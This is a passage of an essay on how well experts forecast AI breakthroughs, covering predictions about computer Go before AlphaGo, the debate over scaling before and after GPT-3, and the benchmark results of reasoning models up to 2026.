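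The method experts had better information, but some were almost as pessimistic. Schaeffer, who had written game-playing programs since the 1980s, recalled in 2014 that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime. David Levy, a chess master who had spent most of his adult life working on game-playing programs, often said that a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. He had a good record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat the world champion in 1997.

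Levy withdrew the forecast in February 2016 and explained why he had made it in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. Besides the number of possible moves, he had been impressed that strong players can't explain why one position is better than another. They talk about "better shape" but can't define it. He had reasoned that programmers couldn't make rapid progress if they couldn't extract this knowledge from experts. That was sound as long as programmers had to write the knowledge in by hand, but AlphaGo learned from records of games, without experts having to explain their judgments.

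In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, with 33 Turing Award winners due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked for a show of hands on when computers would beat people at Go, counting down from ninety years in steps of ten. A fair number chose ten years, but only one person chose less than ten, and the others laughed. He was right, but he cited progress in areas such as facial expression analysis, which had nothing to do with AlphaGo.

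This poll is weak evidence. Some people probably took "ten years" to mean "within ten years", and many never raised a hand. Ken Thompson, a panellist and computer chess pioneer, had also just told the audience that around 1980 everyone but him had been over-optimistic about chess. By one account, his own forecast had been 2011, fourteen years after Deep Blue's victory.

Coulom's forecast is harder to dismiss, because nobody knew more about the best programs of the time. In the spring of 2014, after Crazy Stone had played a professional with a handicap, a reporter for WIRED asked him when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the WIRED article, also includes the reporter's view that ten years might be too optimistic, and notes that many Go players doubted a machine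 would ever win. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about 17 months later. If Coulom meant an even chance within ten years, spread evenly so that each year carried the same risk, his forecast implied about a 9 per cent chance of a win within 17 months.

### The missing value function

A 2012 reference book on reinforcement learning contains the clearest example of judging a goal by current tools. Its chapter on the future of the field noted that the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, and said that reinforcement learning "can hardly be employed well" for such games because an accurate value function was very difficult to represent and learn. A value function gives the likely result of a game from any position, which is what AlphaGo's value network computes.

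The judgement was reasonable in 2012. Most earlier work had used linear value functions, which multiply each feature of a position by a weight and add up the results. Researchers had tried training neural networks to evaluate Go positions, but even on small boards these played like weak beginners. But that same year, deep neural networks achieved unprecedented results in recognising images, and a Go board can be treated as a 19-by-19 image.

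In the same passage, the experts also identified what was missing. They wrote that it would be very interesting to find learning methods that could approximate the value function of a complex game quite accurately and still be very fast to evaluate. DeepMind met the first requirement and largely avoided the second. Silver and colleagues note that deep networks take several orders of magnitude longer to evaluate than linear functions. They ran the networks on separate chips while the search continued, and accepted that the program would examine far fewer positions. The experts were therefore right about the most important obstacle but wrong to assume that evaluation had to be very fast.

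The passage described existing methods and gave no date, so it wasn't strictly a failed forecast. Like Rutherford's statement, with its qualifier about present knowledge, it could be entirely correct and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how close the goal was. Under the 2014 blog post about WIRED's article, a reader asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning to play Go, which is close to a description of AlphaGo. The same reader added that the approach "would not achieve state-of-the-art results".

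### Insiders who expected it sooner

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, was one of the few people who publicly named a date and got it right. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that someone could build a world-champion-level machine within ten years. He was a method expert, though his experience was in chess. He reasoned that a program can skip most lines of play once its search has shown that they can't affect its choice of move, which would make searching Go about as manageable as searching chess had been. He estimated that one new chip could search 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue. Using 480 of these chips together would multiply the speed by another 100, and so would a decade of hardware progress, making the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

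Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. He expected a machine that would examine more than 100 trillion positions per second, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. He also thought Monte Carlo methods wouldn't play a significant role, but AlphaGo used them. Numenware's reply to his article, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had called them obviously the most promising direction.

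Kocsis, co-inventor of the leading method, was more optimistic than Hsu. "We are not far from reaching the level of a professional Go player," he said in the February 2007 news story *Algorithm helps computers beat humans at Go*, though he admitted that the full board was still hard. Reaching that level took more than eight years. "Not far" is too vague to score as a forecast, but few readers would have taken it to mean eight years, so Kocsis probably expected too much of his method.

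Several other insiders also expected the win fairly soon. In 2011 the Japanese Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and estimated that machines would overtake people in four years. In early 2015 the researcher Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said superhuman Go would take at most five years. Game-AI experts at a meeting around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

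The source for Bowling's answer and the agreement at the meeting is Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress. Soon after the Fan Hui result, he objected to the claim that AlphaGo had shocked experts. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts on computer Go, and thought the claim that a win was a decade away rested on selected remarks such as Coulom's. He and others had said before AlphaGo's win that Coulom was too pessimistic. Brundage was recalling conversations after the event, when it is easy to remember the people who were right, but his complaint about the missing evidence is correct.

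The AlphaGo paper itself has this weakness. Silver and colleagues describe a win over a professional as "previously believed to be at least a decade away" and cite three works in support. Two are a survey of computer games from 2000 and a review of computer Go from 2002, and anyone who said "at least a decade" in those years was right. The only recent source is the WIRED article, which was built around a guess by Coulom, who disliked making predictions.

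Other experts said they were surprised. On the day of publication, Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, another AI researcher, said many experts had not expected it within the next decade. These statements are some evidence that experts commonly expected the breakthrough to take longer, but nobody had recorded that expectation beforehand.

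### One stone a year

Even simple extrapolation would have given a good forecast. Programs had gained about one stone of playing strength per year for decades. In June 2012 Zen, largely the work of one programmer, held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, a popular Go server. The best professionals were less than five stones stronger. Zen had beaten one of them with a four-stone handicap that March, which suggests a gap of about four stones.

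Dividing the gap in stones by the number of stones gained per year gives the number of years programs should need to catch up. A gap of four stones gives June 2016, and a gap of five gives June 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, so these estimates were 3 and 15 months too late. Coulom's forecast, made two years later, was more than eight years too late, even though it was about an easier goal.

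The inputs were rough. Different rating systems disagree by a stone or two, so a gap of five stones could have been from three to seven, which would put the date between 2015 and 2019. The long-run rate is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats a warning from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading early programs, that the data is poor for the years before programs played on KGS. Programs seldom entered human tournaments before then, so few had ratings.

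The choice of period matters more. By 2015 Crazy Stone and Zen were at 6 dan, only one rank above Zen's level in 2012. Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that progress had slowed in recent years. In the spring of 2014, programs still needed four handicap stones against a professional, as Zen had two years before. At one stone every three years, closing that gap would have taken twelve more years. Coulom's "maybe ten years" is close to an extrapolation of the recent trend, so his error need not have come from how hard his own work felt.

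The 2012 calculation came close partly because two errors cancelled out. If programs had improved by one stone per year, the best would have been a little above 8 dan by October 2015. Crazy Stone and Zen were about two stones below that level, and AlphaGo, which was about five stones stronger than either, was about three stones above it. Someone who trusted the trend in 2012 would have been right about the date but wrong about how steadily programs would improve. Yamashita's forecast is stronger evidence for the method because he made it beforehand. He expected machines to overtake people in 2015, only about a year too early.

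### Method, hardware and effort

AlphaGo's five-stone lead had several causes, which the ratings in the AlphaGo paper partly separate. In these ratings, a 230-point lead means winning about 79 per cent of games and corresponds to about one amateur dan. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are graphics chips that run neural networks well.

| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
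| AlphaGo without its value network | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

Without its value network, AlphaGo was about two stones stronger than Crazy Stone, mostly because of its policy network. Adding the value network gained another two stones, and running the program on many machines gained one more. By this estimate, about four of the five stones came from better methods rather than more hardware.

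Brundage pointed to results that make hardware look more important. On the least hardware DeepMind tested, AlphaGo's rating was about 2,200, just over one stone above Crazy Stone. On the most, its rating was well over 3,000, so additional chips improved the same algorithm by about four stones. The two calculations are compatible because the new networks needed a lot of computing power to be useful. More chips might also have helped Crazy Stone, but nobody had tested it on a comparable cluster.

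DeepMind also put in far more work. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, whereas one or two people had built most of its rivals. One commenter on the 2014 blog post had guessed ten more years but added that the date was hard to predict because Go research had such a small budget. No one could predict from Coulom's experience, or from a trend line built on the work of hobbyists and small research groups, when a large company would take an interest. Levy said his mistake was not foreseeing that Hassabis would decide to work on Go.

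AlphaGo was a jump in performance, but its method was less of a surprise, because most of its parts had been public for at least a year. According to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind and a team in Edinburgh independently trained networks to predict expert moves in 2014. Facebook's program, the work of one or two researchers, used neural networks to gain two or three ranks within months and reach 5 dan. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range, reportedly also by using neural networks. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called the technology "very much continuous" with recent work.

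### What DeepMind's team expected

Project members had seen results that nobody else had. In December 2014 they published a network that won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi without any search. Ten months later AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and for more than three months hardly anyone outside the company knew. An independent expert who gave Coulom's answer in December 2015 would have been forecasting something that had already happened. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that most scientists know less than the people at the front of their field and don't correct for it.

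DeepMind made its clearest forecast shortly before the match against Lee. Cauwet and Teytaud, both computer Go researchers, wrote in *Human vs Machine* that Fan was only among the world's top 600 or 700 players and that, according to experts, a player of Lee's strength would have beaten the October program comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed about the October program but insisted that the current one was much stronger. They had improved both networks and the search and moved to faster chips. Cauwet and Teytaud noted that only DeepMind could test the new version, so its optimistic prediction might prove reliable, and the prediction turned out to be right.

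This forecast was made weeks ahead with test results in hand, so it can't show whether the team foresaw the win years earlier. The AlphaGo paper describes what other people had expected but gives no earlier forecast by the team. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, likewise wrote that the win came "a decade before many experts thought possible" and didn't mention his own expectations. The company put so many people on the project that its leaders probably thought success was possible, but companies also fund projects they think are unlikely to succeed.

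### How far off the insiders were

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go fan | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | About 80 years too late |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, method expert | About 2004 | Not in his lifetime | Too late |
| David Levy, method expert | After 1994 | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Levente Kocsis, method expert | 2007 | "Not far" from professional level | Took over 8 years |
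| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, method expert | 2007 | Within 10 years | Right |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, method expert | 2011 | 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| Turing centenary audience | 2012 | Nearly all said 10 years or more | At least 6 years too late |
| Rémi Coulom, method expert | 2014 | Maybe 10 years | Over 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, method expert | 2015 | At most 5 years | Right |

The forecasts that were far off all predicted a win later than it came, which supports Yudkowsky. But these forecasts aren't a random sample, since journalists and forum users picked out many of them because they were wrong. The insiders also revised their forecasts over time. Schaeffer went from "not in my lifetime" to thinking a win might come soon, because he had watched Monte Carlo programs improve.

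Closeness to the work doesn't explain whose forecasts were most accurate. Coulom had written one of the two strongest Go programs, but his forecast was less accurate than those of Hsu and Bowling, whose experience was in chess and poker. Yamashita also wrote Go programs, and his forecast was within about a year of being right. Yamashita extended a measured trend and Hsu worked from the expected growth in computing power, while Hut and Levy looked at what programs couldn't yet do. These are too few people to prove that extending trends is more accurate than judgement, especially as anyone doing so in 2014 could have chosen the slow recent years and agreed with Coulom.

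Go also can't count as a successful prediction for Yudkowsky, because he published his essay more than a year after the match in Seoul. He had followed the case closely, and *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread from early 2016, already reported his view that the win over Fan Hui was a big deal. An independent test of his argument has to use breakthroughs that came after 2017.

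## Who doubted GPT-3 and who expected it, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI, an American AI company, announced GPT-3 in May 2020, more than two years after Yudkowsky's essay. GPT-3 is a program that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI's researchers had made an already public design more than a hundred times larger, and the larger version could do things that nobody had trained it to do. Few people had tried to predict when this would happen, though people had tried to predict when a program would defeat a Go champion. The forecasts from the time are mostly about whether making models larger would keep improving them, and only indirectly about when.

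### Language models and few-shot use

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 50 per cent, and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The model's prediction error is the average over a long text it hasn't seen before. An average of 2.3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

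Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually fine-tuned it. They collected thousands of examples of the job and used them to adjust the network's connections again. Few-shot use leaves the connections unchanged. The user types a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. To get a translation, the user might enter several English words, each with its French equivalent, and then one English word alone.

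GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. GPT-2 mostly lacked few-shot ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 for this ability on more than two dozen sets of language tasks, typically with 10 to 100 examples before each question.

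GPT-3 set records on some of these tests. On LAMBADA, it correctly guessed the last word of a passage 86.4 per cent of the time, up from a previous best of 68 per cent. It correctly answered 71.2 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, more than any fine-tuned system, including one that could look things up. Without any fine-tuning, it scored 88.6 per cent on the original Winograd schemas, the test one of Yudkowsky's panellists had named.

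GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks. It couldn't spell words backwards, and it did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It scored about 47 per cent on high-school English exams, while the best fine-tuned model scored 90 per cent.

### A formula for prediction error

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. They worked at OpenAI, where they had trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. For computing power it is

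L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used for training, and C₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that developers divide the computing power in the best way between a larger model and more training.

If C grows tenfold, L is multiplied by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11 per cent. A hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of model size or data also lowers the error by only a few per cent. But the gains were regular, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them stopping.

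They also worked out that with ten times the computing power, developers should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI followed this advice for GPT-3, but newer scaling laws, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, later replaced it. In May 2022, Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* cited the newer laws and described the largest existing models as undertrained.

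Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law would eventually fail. Their formulas for computing power and for data contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though they thought this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was within that margin of error, so OpenAI's researchers couldn't rule out that the curve would flatten. Brown and colleagues extended the trend to about a hundred times more computing power and found at most a slight departure from it.

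### Why the curve did not reveal the abilities

A forecaster who trusted the scaling law in January 2020 would have been right about GPT-3's prediction error but wouldn't have known what GPT-3 could do. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this when they compared their curve to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which inventions are behind it. They wrote that steady improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

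Arithmetic is the clearest example. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text. The table compares the two largest, each given a prompt with 50 solved problems before the question.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About half correct | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
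| Four-digit addition | Under 10% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |

This increase in parameters should cut prediction error by only about 18 per cent, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size. Memorised answers can't explain much of the improvement, because a search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems found only 17.

Prediction error is an average over every token, and any given ability is irrelevant to most tokens. Branwen's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives the example of a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random when the context makes the answer obvious. Any reader would notice the mistakes, but correcting them all would lower the model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Someone who sees the average fall by that much can't tell whether the model has learned to use pronouns,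 to add, or to spell a few more rare words.

The scoring also makes some abilities appear more suddenly than they develop. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 50 per cent of the time, and the digits are independent, it will get about 13 per cent of the answers right. If a larger model gets each digit right 95 per cent of the time, it will get about 86 per cent of the answers right.

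GPT-3's prediction error was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at about 1.73 compared with 2.3 in the same unit. Branwen thought the error had halved, which would make the new abilities less surprising, but that comparison used bits for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3.

Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted the model size at which few-shot ability would appear. In December 2020 Branwen added to the essay that almost no researcher was willing to say publicly what models with a trillion or more parameters could do. Extending a trend had worked fairly well for Go because the trend measured what people wanted to forecast, playing strength. With language models, the measure that followed a smooth curve was not the one people wanted to forecast.

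### The case against larger models

A month before GPT-3 appeared, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that language research was suffering because it ignored the physical world and the social interactions that give words their meaning. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, was one of the twelve authors. They argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", citing a recent doubling of model size, to 17 billion parameters, that had raised the best LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues quote this argument in the GPT-3 paper.

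If they had extrapolated from that figure, they would have come close to one of GPT-3's results. Going from 17 billion to 175 billion parameters takes about 3.4 doublings. At 1.5 points per doubling, the score should have risen from 68 to about 73 per cent. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent with no examples in front of the question. Adding examples, which made it clear that the answer had to be a single word, raised the score to 86.4 per cent. The researchers had treated small gains as a reason to stop, and hadn't allowed for a better way of using the model.

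Their larger argument was about what words mean to a system that has only read text, which a LAMBADA score can't settle. GPT-3's results on physical common sense gave that argument some support. The model set a record of 82.8 per cent on a test of how everyday objects behave, but its scores rose little with model size and were more than 10 points below human performance.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked on language processing and had built a chatbot with GPT-2, wrote the most detailed early criticism of the results. *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* appeared in late May 2020, before outsiders could try the model. Nostalgebraist admired language models and thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it had shown how much a larger network could do. To nostalgebraist, GPT-3 seemed to make the same point with an even larger network.

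nostalgebraist also doubted that the model was learning from its examples. On SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, one example helped, but further examples seemed to add little. The arithmetic tests used 50 examples, and nobody who can add needs to see a fiftieth sum to understand the task. Perhaps GPT-3 had already learned arithmetic from its training text and the examples only showed it which skill to use.

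In the comments, nostalgebraist went through the paper's graphs task by task. On many tasks, including the word-meaning test and at least five of the six reading tests, the few-shot score had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters and was still well below that of fine-tuned models. In the blogger's experience, spending a few days preparing examples for fine-tuning gave better results than anything possible without them. Nostalgebraist concluded that as a practical tool "fine-tuning will always be preferred".

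A commenter called dxu read the same graphs differently. On eight tasks, including arithmetic, performance was flat or erratic in small models and then rose sharply in larger ones. This suggested that tasks still showing no improvement might also improve once models were large enough. nostalgebraist replied that most of the supposed jumps were indistinguishable from noise. Each test used too few questions to settle the matter, and nobody had a larger model to try.

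### Which objections held

Some of the flat scores depended on how the question was worded. Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings of the word-meaning test without success. According to a later comment on nostalgebraist's post, a user named Matt Brockman then closed half the gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned systems by changing only the prompt, the text given to the model. The original score had understated what GPT-3 could do, so it was a poor basis for predicting how larger models would perform.

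Later models did much better on broad tests too. In September 2020 researchers introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, while guessing would give about 25. By June 2022 the best score was 68 per cent, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4, close to the estimated 89.8 for experts in each subject. These figures, from the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, contradict nostalgebraist's judgement that few-shot scores on most tasks showed no clear trend towards human level.

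The prediction about fine-tuning was only partly wrong. Ordinary people did come to use language models by typing instructions, without preparing any data. But OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT, the program that made this popular in late 2022, to follow instructions. It did this once for everyone, so each user no longer had to.

nostalgebraist later reviewed the post and still endorsed most of it, particularly the doubts about calling few-shot use a kind of learning. The review withdrew the claim that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind that anyone could imagine, and admitted that it was valuable to find out what happened at such a size. nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompts for practical work, and felt "blindsided" when OpenAI started selling access to the model for that purpose.

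Something similar happened with MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. When its creators introduced it in January 2021, the best model solved about 7 per cent. Scores were rising very slowly with model size, and the creators wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale. By June 2022 a model had reached 50 per cent. Training and prompting had improved along with size, and the creators' claim depended on the trend continuing, so the result doesn't prove them wrong about the need for better methods. But anyone who expected slow progress because gains from scale were slow was badly wrong.

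Both nostalgebraist and Branwen thought the standard tests missed what was most impressive about these models. nostalgebraist was struck by a small experiment in which GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented word and had to use it in a sentence. It did so sensibly in all six attempts. Gary Marcus had focused on that kind of task when he criticised GPT-2. Branwen thought nobody could have guessed from the test scores how inventive GPT-3's stories and jokes would be.

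### What OpenAI's researchers expected

The scaling-law paper, whose ten authors all worked on GPT-3, is the best evidence of what project members believed beforehand. In January 2020 they wrote that their results strongly suggested larger models would continue to improve, and that "big models may be more important than big data". But they had forecast only prediction error, and said it was important to find out whether lower error would bring better performance on useful tasks.

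There are a few earlier signs of confidence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying in the summer of 2019 that a neural network with enough computing power and data "will do amazing things". The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, thought GPT-3 had confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew. Neither prediction specified an ability, a size or a date, so either would have been hard to disprove.

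Project members had been surprised by scale before, when OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalled that the team "kept waiting for the magic to run out". Another co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, remembered colleagues saying before the project that reinforcement learning might be a dead end, and called it a big surprise that existing methods worked so well with enough computing power. These are recollections, but they are more believable than claims of foresight because neither man claimed to have known all along.

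OpenAI's spending is better evidence of what it believed than general statements are. Branwen estimated that the computing power for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, a large sum for a single training run at the time. OpenAI, originally a non-profit, had added a company that could take investment. By Branwen's account, its leaders were betting that simple networks would become intelligent if they were large enough, which their competitors didn't believe.

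OpenAI's competitors DeepMind and Google Brain, both Google laboratories, had the money, hardware and researchers to build a model like GPT-3. Branwen thought Google Brain was too focused on practical products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence by inventing a suitable algorithm for each part. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits what the laboratories published. Five months after GPT-3's announcement, Branwen knew of no other organisation that had released a comparable model larger than 17 billion parameters. By May 2022 both laboratories had made scaling a priority.

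Branwen was also surprised, and admits in the essay to having expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters. Despite the published scaling laws, several other large models had made Branwen think that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond that size might be hard to justify. Branwen wrote in 2020 that "I was wrong and they were right" about scaling's advocates, after being highly sceptical of them since 2004.

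Elsewhere in the same essay, Branwen says the progress of the 2010s was easy to predict for anyone who had listened to the right people. The main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected affordable computers to rival the human brain in the 2020s. The essay does not really contradict itself, because Moravec forecast roughly when computers would be powerful enough, not few-shot use, which nobody had forecast. But calling the progress easy to predict depends on knowing which people turned out to be right.

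### Why method experts disagreed

Nearly everyone in this dispute was a method expert or followed the research closely, so knowledge of the field doesn't explain who was right. Access to the published evidence doesn't explain it either. The scaling laws had been public for four months when GPT-3 appeared. Branwen had read them and still expected the curve to bend, and nostalgebraist accepted that prediction error would keep falling smoothly.

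Private access mattered more after OpenAI built GPT-3 than before. In May 2020, OpenAI's researchers could use the model as much as they liked, while critics had only tables and a few samples, so project members had better grounds for judging it. But they had no larger model to look at when they decided to build GPT-3, and Google's researchers had the means to run the same experiment.

Differences in which trend line people trusted explain more of the disagreement. OpenAI's researchers followed prediction error and expected new abilities to come as it fell. Bisk and colleagues looked at small gains on one test, and nostalgebraist looked at few-shot scores. Those critics were also extrapolating, but from measurements that happened to be less useful. At the time, choosing between these measurements was a matter of judgement, because nobody had shown that lower prediction error would bring the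 abilities people wanted.

Yudkowsky's explanation fits part of this case well. Like a scientist who judges a distant goal by what current tools can do, nostalgebraist judged a new way of using models by how well the existing way worked, and underestimated how useful the new way would become. But difficulty didn't discourage the blogger, who if anything seemed to find making the network larger too easy to be interesting.

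Branwen's less charitable explanation is that experts mainly want to protect the status quo, calm the public and stay respectable. Researchers without millions of dollars to spend had reason to hope that size wouldn't matter, because their own projects would count for less if it did. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because it needed investors to believe in scale. It also had less to lose than DeepMind, which it couldn't have beaten with DeepMind's own methods. Such incentives may have influenced what people chose to work on, but they existed on both sides and can't show whose forecast was better. They also poorly explain why nostalgebraist criticised the models, since the blogger was enthusiastic about them.

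Selection also distorts the record, because many researchers believed just as firmly in approaches that failed, and few people now remember their forecasts. Suppose twenty groups each back a different idea with a 5 per cent chance of success. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group succeeds, and its members will seem to have had special insight even if they had none. People would now be quoting advocates of the automatic design of neural networks if that approach had won. Branwen was once very interested in it, but had concluded by 2022 that the computing power spent on it had been wasted compared with simply making a standard model larger.

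OpenAI's success wasn't just luck, however. Its researchers published a formula relating a model's error to the computing power used to train it, and the formula held closely over another hundredfold increase in computing power. That is much less likely to happen by chance than a vague belief in scale turning out to be right. The selection problem applies more strongly to the researchers' broader hope that falling error would produce general abilities, because they hadn't stated it precisely enough for anyone to score.

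Hindsight makes it harder to tell who expected GPT-3's results. Branwen writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the first reaction was mostly scoffing, but that half a year later the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had predicted the result all along. According to a February 2021 workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, participants still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected larger models to be even better at learning from a few examples.

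### Surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4

Even after GPT-3's success, the next models surprised people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that year Bengio, who had joined others in arguing against relying on scale, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence, which reports his testimony, also quotes Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had warned about tricks for solving Winograd schemas. Hofstadter said he had thought anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard.

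The blog's author, who awarded research grants, had heard similar things from many machine-learning academics in private. Some had already used the free version of ChatGPT and were still surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason. In a mid-2022 survey, AI researchers also expected several abilities to take years, but these arrived within months. The private remarks are weaker evidence than the survey, because people who weren't surprised had less reason to mention it.

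Those who believed in scale also made mistakes. In May 2022 Branwen predicted that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT's success pushed them into doing so within about a year. Branwen later called this the most important wrong prediction in the essay, and thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be.

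## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

Larger language models kept improving after GPT-4, but they made almost no progress on some puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, solved 5 per cent in 2024.

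In December 2024 OpenAI's new o3 system solved 75.7 per cent of the tasks on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

o3 was a reasoning model, a language model that developers train by trial and error to work through long chains of steps before it answers. OpenAI had released its first, o1, three months earlier. Researchers then built harder tests to show what such models still couldn't do. Some of them also said how long they expected their tests to last, so their forecasts can be compared with the results.

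### How the training works

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, traces the idea behind reasoning models to 2022, when researchers found that language models reason better when prompted to write out their steps. A network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so a model that answers at once can do little computation on a hard problem. Writing out steps allows more computation, and the model can use each step when writing the next.

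To train a reasoning model, developers start with an ordinary language model and a large collection of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program checks them, and the developers adjust the network to favour the successful ones, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo's won games. In a simple version, a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the size of the adjustment depends on how far a solution's score is above or below the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

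The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end become more common because solutions that include them are more often correct.

If every attempt at a problem fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. Suppose the model gets 64 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, only about 6 per cent of problems will produce any success to learn from. At one success in a hundred tries the figure is 47 per cent, and at one in twenty it is 96 per cent. All three success rates would give a test score of 5 per cent or less, so someone who sees only a low score can't tell whether rapid improvement is close.

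Extra time helps a trained model mainly because the model can catch its own mistakes. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it will get the whole solution right about 36 per cent of the time. If it checks its work and repairs three-quarters of its errors, its success rate rises to about 78 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that this kind of training can automate a field under two conditions. The original language model must already contain enough knowledge about the field, and there must be an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well.

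### How long the tests lasted

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | Over 4 years |
| FrontierMath | About 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) | 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 months |
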